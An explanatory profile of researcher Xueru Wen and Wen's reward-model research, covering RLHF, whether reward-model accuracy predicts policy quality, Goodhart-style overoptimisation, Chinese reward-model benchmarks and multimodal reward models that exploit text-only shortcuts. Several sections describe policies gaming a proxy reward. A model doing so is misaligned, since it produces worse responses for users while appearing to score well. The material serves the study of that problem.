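# Xueru Wen: reward model research at the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences

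## Xueru Wen's career, and what a reward model does

Xueru Wen is a researcher in natural language processing at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, part of the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing. Since 2024 Wen has worked mostly on how to train language models to do what people want, and in particular on reward models, which score a model's responses during training so that people don't have to judge each one. Wen's best-known paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. It examined whether a reward model that agrees more often with human judges on a test set also produces a better language model, and found a positive but weak link.

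The result matters because developers rely heavily on that agreement figure. They could instead train a language model with each candidate reward model and evaluate the results, but this takes far more computation. Wen and colleagues also point out that a poor outcome would not show whether the reward model or the later training was at fault.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers as people would like. People first read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and their choices make up the preference data.

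Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number. Usually they build it from an existing language model; Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta had released openly. The usual training rule rests on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then in its simplest form

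P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. This penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case the weights shift more. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding ten to both does not change the probability. The scores could therefore drift anywhere, and Wen and colleagues include a regularisation term on the squares of the scores, a common way to keep them near zero.

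In the last stage, optimisation, researchers train the language model to earn the highest average score from the reward model. They call the language model a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Human judges take no further part unless someone collects new comparisons. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. If the reward model scores bad responses highly, the policy can learn to produce them.

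The most common check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. In an invented example, two reward models score four responses that explain why leaves change colour in autumn. People rank the responses from A (best) to D (worst). B reads well but contains a mistake about the chemistry.

| Response | People's ranking | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
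|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 2nd | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 3rd | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| D | 4th | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Four responses make six pairs. Reward model 1 puts only A and B in the wrong order, and reward model 2 only C and D, so each has an accuracy of five in six, or 83 per cent.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With the four responses here, reward model 1 selects B, which contains the chemical mistake, and reward model 2 selects A, the response people liked best. The two models have the same accuracy but give different results because best-of-n sampling keeps only the top-ranked response, so an error near the bottom of the ranking has no effect. One toy example proves little about real reward models, but it shows how accuracy can fail to predict the final behaviour.

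Unlike best-of-n sampling, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, changes the policy's weights. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO compares each score with an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in better-than-expected responses more probable and those in worse-than-expected responses less probable.

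The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each step. With a common setting of 20 per cent, once a token's probability has risen from 10 to 12 per cent, raising it further does not improve the algorithm's objective until the next round. The small steps add up over many rounds, so under reward model 1 the policy would write more and more responses like B, and perhaps end with responses quite unlike any the human judges compared.

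Both methods are in everyday use. *Reward Model 介绍* ("Introduction to reward models"), a documentation page for the Chinese model-training toolkit XTuner, lists them along with the use of reward models to filter training data or to label preference pairs in place of people. A flaw in a reward model can therefore also reach a language model through the data the language model is trained on, even if nobody runs PPO.

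### From entity recognition to reward models

Wen's first papers were about named entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place or protein. dblp's *Xueru Wen*, the entry for Wen in a standard bibliography of computer science, begins with two preprints on this topic from October 2022, written with the same five co-authors. Names can sit inside other names, as the place name "Jilin" does in "Jilin University", and methods that give each word one label cannot handle this.

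In *End-to-End Entity Detection with Proposer and Regressor*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) borrowed a solution from computer vision, where programs routinely draw overlapping boxes around objects in a picture. Their network has a proposer, which picks out stretches of text that may be names, and a regressor, which adjusts the borders and type of each stretch layer by layer. The method reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms) of 80.74 on GENIA, a collection of biomedical texts, and 72.38 on WeiboNER, drawn from Chinese social media. Both were the best results reported at the time. The paper appeared in *Neural Processing Letters* in 2023 and gives Wen's affiliation as the College of Computer Science and Technology at Jilin University, in Changchun, north-eastern China. The other preprint treated the same task as labelling a sequence of words, using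 a star-shaped graph and supervision from the entity types.

Wen's connection to the Beijing group first appears in a 2023 paper at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, written with Xiaoyang Chen, Xuanang Chen, Ben He and Le Sun. The paper is about pseudo relevance feedback, a classic search technique that runs a query, assumes the top results are relevant, and uses them to improve the query before searching again. This helps, but the second search takes time. Wen and the co-authors moved the feedback step offline, so a live search needs only one pass.

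By the time of the ICLR paper, first posted as a preprint in October 2024, Wen was affiliated with both the ISCAS laboratory and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to a footnote in the paper, Wen did the work as an intern at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social media app known abroad as RedNote. The footnote doesn't give dates for the internship. Wen doesn't list Xiaohongshu as an affiliation on that paper or on *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a guide to building and testing Chinese reward models.

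### The publication record

In February 2026, dblp listed twelve works by Wen, if a preprint and its published version count as one. Wen is first author of eight. Two papers from later in 2026, neither with Wen as first author, bring the total to fourteen. In the table, "preprint" means that no published version was found in these records.

| Year and venue | Wen as first author | Wen in another position |
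|---|---|---|
| 2022, preprint | Entity recognition with a star-shaped graph | |
| 2023, *Neural Processing Letters* | Entity detection | |
| 2023, SIGIR | Faster retrieval | |
| 2025, ICLR | Reward model accuracy | |
| 2025, ACL, main papers | Chinese reward models | |
| 2025, ACL, Findings | Reducing false statements | Step-by-step criticism of reasoning (4th) |
| 2025, ACL, demonstrations | | Alignment toolkit (10th of 15) |
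| 2025, NAACL | | Transferable post-training (2nd) |
| 2025, ICML | | Reward models for text and images (2nd) |
| 2025, preprints | Recursive self-critiquing; reinforcement learning for general reasoning | |
| 2026, ICML | | Confidence and reasoning (2nd) |
| 2026, preprint | | Learning from failed attempts (4th) |

ACL and NAACL are computational linguistics conferences, while ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general. Several of the 2025 papers had been circulating as preprints since 2024, which partly explains why that year looks so productive.

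Two of the joint papers are less directly about reward models. In *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to capture how further training shifts a small model's raw scores for the next token, then attached that network to other models to give them similar gains. In *AutoAlign*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) released an open-source toolkit of methods for aligning language models with little human labelling. Xinyu Lu, a laboratory colleague who also worked on several of Wen's own papers, is first author of both.

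### The laboratory and the company

The senior names that recur are Le Sun, Xianpei Han, Hongyu Lin and Yaojie Lu, all from the ISCAS laboratory. Sun has been there longest. According to *孙乐*, a third-party directory entry on X-MOL, Sun came to ISCAS as a postdoctoral researcher in 1998, has been a research professor since 2010, and works on Chinese information processing and retrieval. Sun was one of the two translators of the Chinese edition of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook in the field. Lu's own page, *Yaojie Lu (陆垚杰)*, last updated in February 2024, lists Lu as a research associate at the laboratory with interests in information extraction and large language models.

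Lu has co-authored all eleven works that Wen has put out since the start of 2024. Sun and Han are on ten of them and Lin is on nine. Ben He, whose affiliation on the ICLR paper is the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, has co-authored five of Wen's papers, starting with the one at SIGIR, and Wen is first author of all five.

Among the Xiaohongshu co-authors, Jie Lou is on eight of the eleven papers, Debing Zhang on seven and Xing Yu on four. Lou had worked with the laboratory before Lou's first paper with Wen. dblp's entry for Yaojie Lu lists a 2023 paper on information extraction by Lou and all four of the senior researchers. The company's researchers joined the work on false statements after it had begun. Its June 2024 preprint has only academic authors, while the version published in 2025 adds Lou, Zhang and Yuqiu Ji, also of Xiaohongshu.

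Lou and Yaojie Lu are the corresponding authors on the ICLR paper, meaning the contacts for readers. That is not evidence that either of them formally supervised Wen, and no public document seems to name a supervisor. Wen's affiliations with Jilin and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences are on record, but the degrees and their dates are not, and no personal page or interview has been found.

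The most recent evidence of Wen's position comes from two 2026 papers on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a March paper with the ICML 2026 proceedings notice, lists Wen's affiliations as ISCAS and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a May preprint, lists the same affiliations for Wen and again lists Lou and Yu under Xiaohongshu. Neither paper gives Wen a job title. The laboratory's senior researchers have also continued to publish together without Wen, for instance in *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), on models that reason at length about problems beyond their ability. No later paper or announcement has surfaced to show whether Wen has since moved.

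## Does a reward model's accuracy predict the policy trained on it?

Nobody can write human preference as a function that a computer can evaluate, so researchers can't directly measure how much quality a policy loses by training on a flawed reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*, Wen and colleagues replace people with a "golden" reward model, whose scores they define as the truth. The policy trains on a different, imperfect model, called the proxy reward model. The golden model then scores the policy's responses, which takes only computing time.

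Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had used the same arrangement at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because the human labels they needed would have cost too much. They trained their proxies on comparisons labelled by the golden model. In the later study, all the reward models are trained on the same public preference data, and none labels data for another. The models differ in how much of that data the researchers corrupted.

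### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

Policy regret is the quality lost, by the golden model's scores, when a policy trains on the proxy and not on the golden model itself. Its exact value depends on the best policy that could exist, which nobody can find. Wen and colleagues estimate it with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_golden − G_start)

Each G is a policy's average golden reward. G_start is the average before any optimisation, G_proxy the average after optimisation on the proxy, and G_golden the average after optimisation on the golden model with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0 and the golden-trained policy averages 3.0. A proxy-trained policy that averages 2.5 has gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the golden-trained policy, so its NDR is 0.75. If it averages 0.6, which is below the starting average, its NDR is −0.2.

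A higher NDR therefore means a smaller loss, although the paper presents NDR as a measure of regret. Its first finding, that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", means that accuracy rises with NDR, and so with the quality of the policy. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that more accurate reward models give worse policies.

### Ten reward models and ninety pairs

The training data came from eight open datasets, some with human judgements and some with rankings by GPT-4. After filtering, 112,400 preference pairs remained, and the researchers set aside 7,052 of them for validation. They trained ten reward models, all starting from Llama 3. For each model, they flipped the labels on a different share of the pairs, which marked the worse response as the better one.

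Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the golden model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. Ten policies per optimisation method cover every pair, because the policy optimised on a given reward model is the golden-trained policy when that model is golden and a proxy-trained policy in the other nine cases. This reuse means the 90 data points are far from independent. In half of the pairs, the model with the noisier training data is treated as golden and the one with cleaner data as the flawed proxy.

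Wen and colleagues tested on RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* to compare reward models on one scale. Its core holds 2,985 pairs of responses in four sections: chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. A typical pair contains a correct program and one with a bug, or a refusal and a harmful answer to a dangerous request. A person has verified which response is better, and a reward model's score is its accuracy at picking that response, with 50 per cent for guessing. Wen and colleagues used the 2,733 distinct prompts and their responses. In their experiment, however, accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy and the golden model rank in the same order, so swapping the two models' roles would not change it, though it could change NDR.

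The researchers then used the same prompts for optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, n was 1,280, which meant scoring nearly 35 million responses across the ten reward models. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero. This penalty lowers the reward more as the policy drifts further from its starting point, with the drift measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had worked much like stopping the training early, and did not raise the golden reward that a policy reached at a given KL divergence.

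### Is the correlation weak?

| Relation between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings, here by accuracy and by NDR. It is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Pearson's measures how close the raw figures come to a straight line, and Kendall's counts how many pairs of items the two rankings put in the same order. The mean reciprocal rank averages the scores of a developer who always picks the most accurate reward model. A pick scores 1 if the resulting policy is the best, 1/2 if it is second best, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. A random choice among nine candidates would average about 0.31, so choosing by accuracy helps a good deal here, but it often misses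 the best model. Wen and colleagues expected best-of-n to do better because it is the more local and stable method.

Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak in the abstract and in their conference slides, but by the usual conventions 0.75 is strong and 0.61 is at least moderate. Squared, these figures mean that the ranking by accuracy accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation in the ranking by NDR under best-of-n, and 37 per cent under PPO. "Weak" does fit the scatter, since reward models with almost the same accuracy led to policies with quite different NDRs. This is the case that matters to developers, who seldom have to choose between a good reward model and one trained on badly corrupted labels.

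A correlation computed over a wide range of quality can be high even if accuracy barely helps to distinguish close competitors. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 for reward models whose accuracies were all between 73 and 76 per cent. But a narrow range cannot fully explain such low correlations, because *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used thirteen reward models chosen for their widely differing benchmark scores and still found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative. These results fit the description "weak" better than the ones it was first applied to.

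### What makes a test set more predictive

If accuracy is to replace a full training run, it matters which prompts and responses are in the test set. Wen and colleagues built test sets with responses from one model at a time and found no consistent advantage in using responses from the model being optimised. Under best-of-n, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.644 with responses from Llama 3, the policy in the experiment, and 0.703 with responses from another model, Vicuna. Under PPO, it was 0.648 with Llama 3 responses and 0.527 with Vicuna responses.

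The quality of the responses mattered more. The researchers sorted many responses to each prompt by golden reward, divided them into bins, and drew the better and the worse response of each test pair from chosen bins. The most predictive pairs combined a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a good response with a middling one for PPO. The result for best-of-n is surprising because in the invented example about autumn leaves, only the mistake near the top did harm. The researchers attribute the difference to the characteristics of the two algorithms but do not explain further. They recommend pairing a response of average quality with one whose quality differs by a suitable amount.

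How well accuracy predicts NDR also depends on the kind of prompt used to measure accuracy. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with NDR on mathematics, compared with 0.244 for accuracy on code prompts. Accuracy on code was the best predictor of NDR on code. For ordinary chat, however, accuracy on the harder chat prompts predicted NDR better than accuracy on ordinary chat did (0.682 against 0.529). Under PPO, by contrast, accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor in four of the five categories, including mathematics, and accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of NDR on mathematics, at 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, which is plausible because the algorithm adjusts a single set of weights for all of them.

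They also had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts while leaving the optimisation prompts unchanged. As that share grew, the correlation barely fell under best-of-n but fell steadily under PPO. A public benchmark never contains exactly the prompts a developer will train on, so the PPO figure of 0.610, which comes from identical prompts, probably overstates the correlation a developer would see.

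The remedy that the authors favour is to collect more responses per prompt. Five responses make ten pairs, and they also allow measures other than accuracy. The best of these was the ξ coefficient, which the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed in 2020. It lines up the responses by golden reward and adds up the jumps in proxy rank from each to the next, so that small jumps mean close agreement. (It would give the same value to a reward model that ranked everything backwards, so it is safe only for models already known to be better than chance.)

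| Measure on the test set | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| ξ coefficient, five responses | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error, five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The last row concerns whether a reward model's confidence is accurate, so that when it implies a 70 per cent chance of preference, it is right 70 per cent of the time. This has almost no bearing on the final policy. The other gains are real but small. The increase from 0.635 to 0.677 is 0.042, about the size of the spread that the authors report for the two-response figure when they redraw the responses (0.039). RewardBench's original pairs, with only two responses each, had reached 0.753 under best-of-n, higher than anything in this table, so the choice of responses can evidently matter more than their number.

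Extra responses also cost money, so Wen and colleagues tested whether they are worth it by simulating annotators who compare two responses at a time and make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. In their setting, an annotator picks the better of two responses one golden point apart 88 per cent of the time. A sorting algorithm then turned the comparisons into a ranking. Ranking five responses can take seven comparisons even with the most efficient method, so one such ranking can cost as much as seven separate pairs. At a fixed budget, more responses still helped under best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded on small budgets. Under PPO they brought no significant advantage. The slides recommend extra responses over extra prompts at a fixed budget but don't mention the PPO result, which is the one that matters to developers who train with PPO.

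### Goodhart's law and the missing variable

The authors look to Goodhart's law for an explanation of why two reward models with the same accuracy can produce different policies. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, this effect is called overoptimisation, where the policy keeps gaining proxy reward while its true quality stalls or falls.

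The mildest form is regressional Goodhart, which arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best, because part of what made that person stand out has nothing to do with basketball. For reward models the assumption is

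proxy score = golden score + independent noise

Suppose that golden scores and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and let ρ be the correlation between proxy and golden scores. Then ρ² equals the variance of the golden scores divided by the variance of the proxy scores. If a response has a proxy score of c, its expected golden score is ρ² × c, and the rest is favourable noise. So ρ² is the share of the proxy reward that is real. Wen and colleagues call this share the "degree of overoptimization". This label is also reversed, since a share of 1 means no overoptimization.

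Accuracy depends on the same ρ. For any two responses, the gap in golden score and the gap in proxy score are again normal variables with correlation ρ, and the proxy orders the pair correctly if both gaps have the same sign. The probability of that is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This closed form is a standard result about normal variables and does not appear in the paper. The authors write accuracy as an integral that they consider too complex to solve analytically, so they compute it numerically, which gives the same curve.

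If the scores contain as much noise as signal, ρ² is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.71. The arcsine is then π/4 and the accuracy 0.75. So when a reward model orders three pairs in four correctly, half of a response's score advantage would be real. A response scored two points above average would on average be one point better than average. The real share drops to about 0.10 at an accuracy of 0.6 and rises to about 0.90 at an accuracy of 0.9.

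If this were the full explanation, accuracy would be all a developer needed. Each accuracy would correspond to exactly one real share, so all 90 pairs would lie on a single curve. The golden reward would also rise more slowly than the proxy reward during optimisation, but never fall.

The measurements agree with neither prediction. When Wen and colleagues estimated the real share from their best-of-n results, some pairs lay well away from the curve. They also tracked the golden reward as n grew. It hardly fell for any proxy when the golden model was trained on uncorrupted labels, but it fell for nearly all of them when the golden model was trained at a flip rate of 0.15. The accuracies were similar in both cases, so something other than accuracy must affect the golden reward.

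Gao and colleagues had seen the same kind of fall and attributed it mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation carries the policy to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The noise itself could also be the cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on the tails of the error's distribution. With long tails, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, optimising the measure can harm the goal. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either would explain why accuracy fails as a predictor, since it describes how a reward model handles ordinary pairs, while the best of 1,280 responses comes from the far end of the distribution.

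### How far the result carries

All ten reward models were trained from the same Llama 3 model on largely the same data. If they share a weakness, such as scoring confident mistakes too highly, the golden model has it too, and the experiment treats the resulting errors as correct scores. Gao and colleagues had already warned that reward models resemble one another, and that a synthetic judge leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

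A check in the appendix avoids this problem. Wen and colleagues used various open-source reward models to pick the best of 32 responses from Llama 3, and had GPT-4o grade the picks on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Grades rose with the reward models' accuracy on the ordinary RewardBench, though models of similar accuracy again gave uneven results. The main pattern therefore holds outside the synthetic setting, although GPT-4o's grades are not human judgments and choosing among 32 responses puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than choosing among 1,280.

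A second doubt is whether randomly flipped labels resemble the flaws of real reward models, which may have seen too little data of some kind or be too small. The appendix covers both cases for best-of-n. To vary size, the researchers trained reward models from the Qwen2.5 family with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. To vary data, they divided the training data into ten parts and trained the first model on one part, the second on two, and so on. The correlation was clearly lower for the models that differed in data than for those that differed in size. The researchers suggest this may be because the models that differed in data were very similar to one another, which fits the suspicion that accuracy separates good reward models from bad ones better than it separates good ones from each other.

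The PPO results are the least reliable. To test whether a KL penalty would make accuracy more predictive, Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with the same reward models at several penalty strengths. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.484 with no penalty to 0.669 at a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.627 at 0.10. Over the same range, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375, so the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy. But the main experiment also used no penalty, and its correlation was 0.610. They do not explain the difference of 0.126, which may come from chance variation between PPO runs or an unreported change in the settings. The difference is nearly three times the gain from using five responses and the ξ coefficient under PPO, and about two-thirds of the apparent effect of the KL penalty.

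## Building better tests and training data for reward models

If accuracy on ready-made pairs is an unreliable guide, developers can look for a harder test or better training data. In *CHEEMS* (ACL, July 2025), Wen and colleagues attempted both for Chinese, where most preference datasets were small or covered a single domain, by building a benchmark, CheemsBench, and a training set, CheemsPreference. Both have about five responses per prompt, consistent with the recommendation drawn from the 2024 experiment to collect more than two.

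### How CheemsBench ranks responses

CheemsBench has 2,492 prompts. The researchers took 1,146 from open datasets, such as a collection of Chinese college entrance exam questions, and 1,346 from instructions that real users wrote. For each prompt, they drew five responses from a pool of twelve language models.

Annotators compared three neighbouring responses at a time, in five tasks given to different people. Five responses form five such triples only if they are arranged in a ring, so every pair gets at least one judgement and half of the pairs get two.

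Sometimes the judgements contradict one another. If one annotator prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three. The researchers treat each judgement as an arrow between two responses and use an algorithm to find loops. It merges the responses in a loop into one group, treats them as tied, and searches again until no loops remain. Sorting the groups then gives the final ranking. The conflict rate between the original judgements and the final ranking was 20 per cent on the open prompts and 22 per cent on the user instructions. When GPT-4o did the annotation, the rates were 26 and 32 per cent.

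This method is cautious, but it discards useful comparisons. If one annotator mistakenly puts the worst of five responses above the best, all five land in the same loop and the prompt yields no comparisons. On average, the method keeps about seven of the ten possible pairs per prompt, or 17,600 in all, though some of the discarded pairs are genuine ties. Human labels are also slow to collect. The 29 annotators averaged about 40 three-way comparisons each per day, so one pass over the benchmark would take one person more than 300 working days.

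A reward model gets two scores on each of the two groups of prompts. The first is accuracy over all pairs, and the second is exact match, the share of prompts for which the model orders every pair correctly. The overall score is the average of all four scores.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Open prompts, accuracy | User instructions, accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 53.5 |
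| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 93.3 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 51.5 |
| CheemsRM (the authors' own) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 65.7 |

The leading open models score almost 20 points or more lower on CheemsBench than on RewardBench, which is in English. Wen and colleagues conclude that reward models have much room to improve in Chinese. But language is probably only part of the reason, since a typical RewardBench pair contains a clear mistake, while CheemsBench requires models to rank five responses that may be close in quality. The researchers' comparison of training sets also suggests that language isn't decisive. When they trained the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one existing dataset at a time, the best English dataset, UltraFeedback, gave accuracies of 76.8 and 74.8 per cent on the Chinese prompts, and the best Chinese one,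 Huozi, only 72.8 and 68.2 per cent.

The UltraFeedback model is also a fairer comparison for CheemsRM than the smaller Skywork model. Its overall score works out to 54.4, so CheemsRM still leads by 11 points. Some of that lead may come from the annotation rules, because the human labels in CheemsPreference and the benchmark follow the same protocol.

### Human labels as a filter for machine labels

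CheemsPreference contains 27,861 user instructions with machine labels. People first labelled a smaller set of 3,260 prompts, which gave 37,618 comparisons. GPT-4o then compared every pair of responses in the large set, with the two responses shown in random order because it tends to favour the later one. Its judgements often formed loops (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the researchers trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter the judgements into a consistent ranking. If the preferred response was the longer one in most pairs, they also dropped some of those pairs until length no longer predicted which response was preferred. The machine-labelled part has 332,370 comparisons, about nine times as many as the human part.

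Training keeps all responses to a prompt in one batch where possible. Five responses then need five scorings, rather than the twenty needed to score their ten pairs separately.

To see what each step contributed, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of the data:

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy | CheemsBench overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 89.7 | 64.7 |
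| GPT-4o labels, unfiltered | 82.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 86.5 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by the human-trained model | 90.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered and balanced | 91.7 | 63.4 |
| Everything combined | 91.9 | 65.7 |

The paper concludes from these figures that AI-generated data, even in large amounts, struggles to capture human preferences fully. The human labels did much better than the unfiltered GPT-4o labels, even with a ninth of the comparisons. They also did better on RewardBench, where the shared annotation protocol gave them no advantage. But the filter removed most of the difference on CheemsBench and reversed it on RewardBench. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-4o's raw verdicts were poor training data and a small set of human labels was enough to fix most of the problem. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the prompt told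 it to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the experiment does not show how well current models would label the same pairs. Each row also comes from a single training run, so the 0.2-point difference between the two filtered versions is too small to interpret.

Wen and colleagues tested whether CheemsBench predicts results in use, but only for best-of-n sampling. They had 26 open reward models each choose the best of 32 responses. For 87 new Chinese instructions, people had already judged all 32 responses against a fixed baseline. GPT-4o judged the choices on two sets of chat questions, one Chinese and one English. CheemsBench scores correlated more strongly with the results on all three tasks than did scores on RewardBench or on versions of CheemsBench labelled by GPT-4o. The human judgments improve on the golden reward model used in the 2024 experiment. But the researchers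 did not train a policy on any of the reward models, and accuracy had been a poorer guide to results with PPO than with best-of-n sampling.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) did include human judgements of trained policies. The team used nine reward models to pick preferred responses, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 on each set of picks, and collected 12,190 votes from users of a public comparison site, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, so they didn't test PPO either.

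### Reward models that ignore the picture

A reward model can also do well on a test set by exploiting patterns that exist only in that dataset. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reward models that judge answers to questions about images. Zichao Li and Wen did the work as interns at Xiaohongshu. The team trained one reward model on each of three public datasets, starting from InternVL2-8B, an open model that takes in images and text. Accuracy averaged 91.4 per cent on test data from the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1 per cent on test data from the other two.

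To find out why, the researchers trained and tested reward models on the text alone. Although the task was to judge statements about a picture, these models lost only 1.2 points on average when tested on the dataset they were trained on. In POVID, for example, one of the datasets, the bad answers are good ones with false details added, so details that nobody asked for are a sign of a bad answer. If the question is what colour the bus is, a model can learn to reject "The bus is red, and a dog is sitting next to it" without using the image. The reward model trained on POVID scored 100 per cent on POVID's test data and 47.8 per cent, worse than guessing, on another dataset.

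Models trained with the images relied on the same shortcuts. On unfamiliar datasets, their accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on the pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Answer length explained little of this, because text-only models still did well after the researchers balanced the lengths of good and bad answers.

Their remedy is to train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and use it to find the examples that require the image. Each model has a penalty L on each example, from the Bradley–Terry training rule, and the main model's penalty is multiplied by

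weight = L_text / (L_text + L_main)

For example, if the main model scores both answers in a pair equally, its penalty is 0.69. If the text-only model favours the right answer, with a penalty of 0.31, the weight is 0.31. If it favours the wrong answer by the same margin, its penalty is 1.31 and the weight is 0.65. The pair that text alone cannot solve therefore has about twice as much influence on the main model. The researchers discard the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no more computation than before.

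Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while accuracy on the original ones fell from 91.4 to 90.2. Smaller versions of InternVL2 gained between six and seven points on the other datasets. The weighting treats a misleading shortcut the same as a legitimate textual reason to reject an answer, such as incoherence, which could be a drawback. The small loss on the original datasets suggests that this did little harm.

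The improved models also chose better responses. The researchers had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The new method beat ordinary training in all nine comparisons, and in three of them, picking with the ordinary reward model was worse than not picking at all. On LLaVA-Bench, answers scored 73.3 without selection, 69.6 when the ordinary POVID model chose them, and 73.8 when the POVID model trained with the new method did. The ordinary POVID model had perfect accuracy on its own test data, so its result is an extreme case of the failure that the 2024 experiment pointed to.

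### Do better benchmarks predict better policies?

Alibaba's Qwen team had noticed the same problem while developing its Qwen2.5 models. In the models' December 2024 technical report, the team wrote that a higher score on reward model benchmarks did not necessarily lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. This was an observation, not a measured correlation.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which test designs would predict better. They worked mainly on mathematics, where the correct answer can replace a golden reward model. For each of 14 reward models, they picked the best of up to 1,024 responses and plotted the proxy reward and the true reward as optimisation increased. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. This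 measure predicted the results of both best-of-n and PPO well, but it takes more than 500,000 scorings per reward model. They therefore compared 16 test designs to find one that would track it with fewer scorings. The table gives r², the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains, for five of them.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | r² with overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Solution by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 |
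| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One response in three styles | 0.21 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

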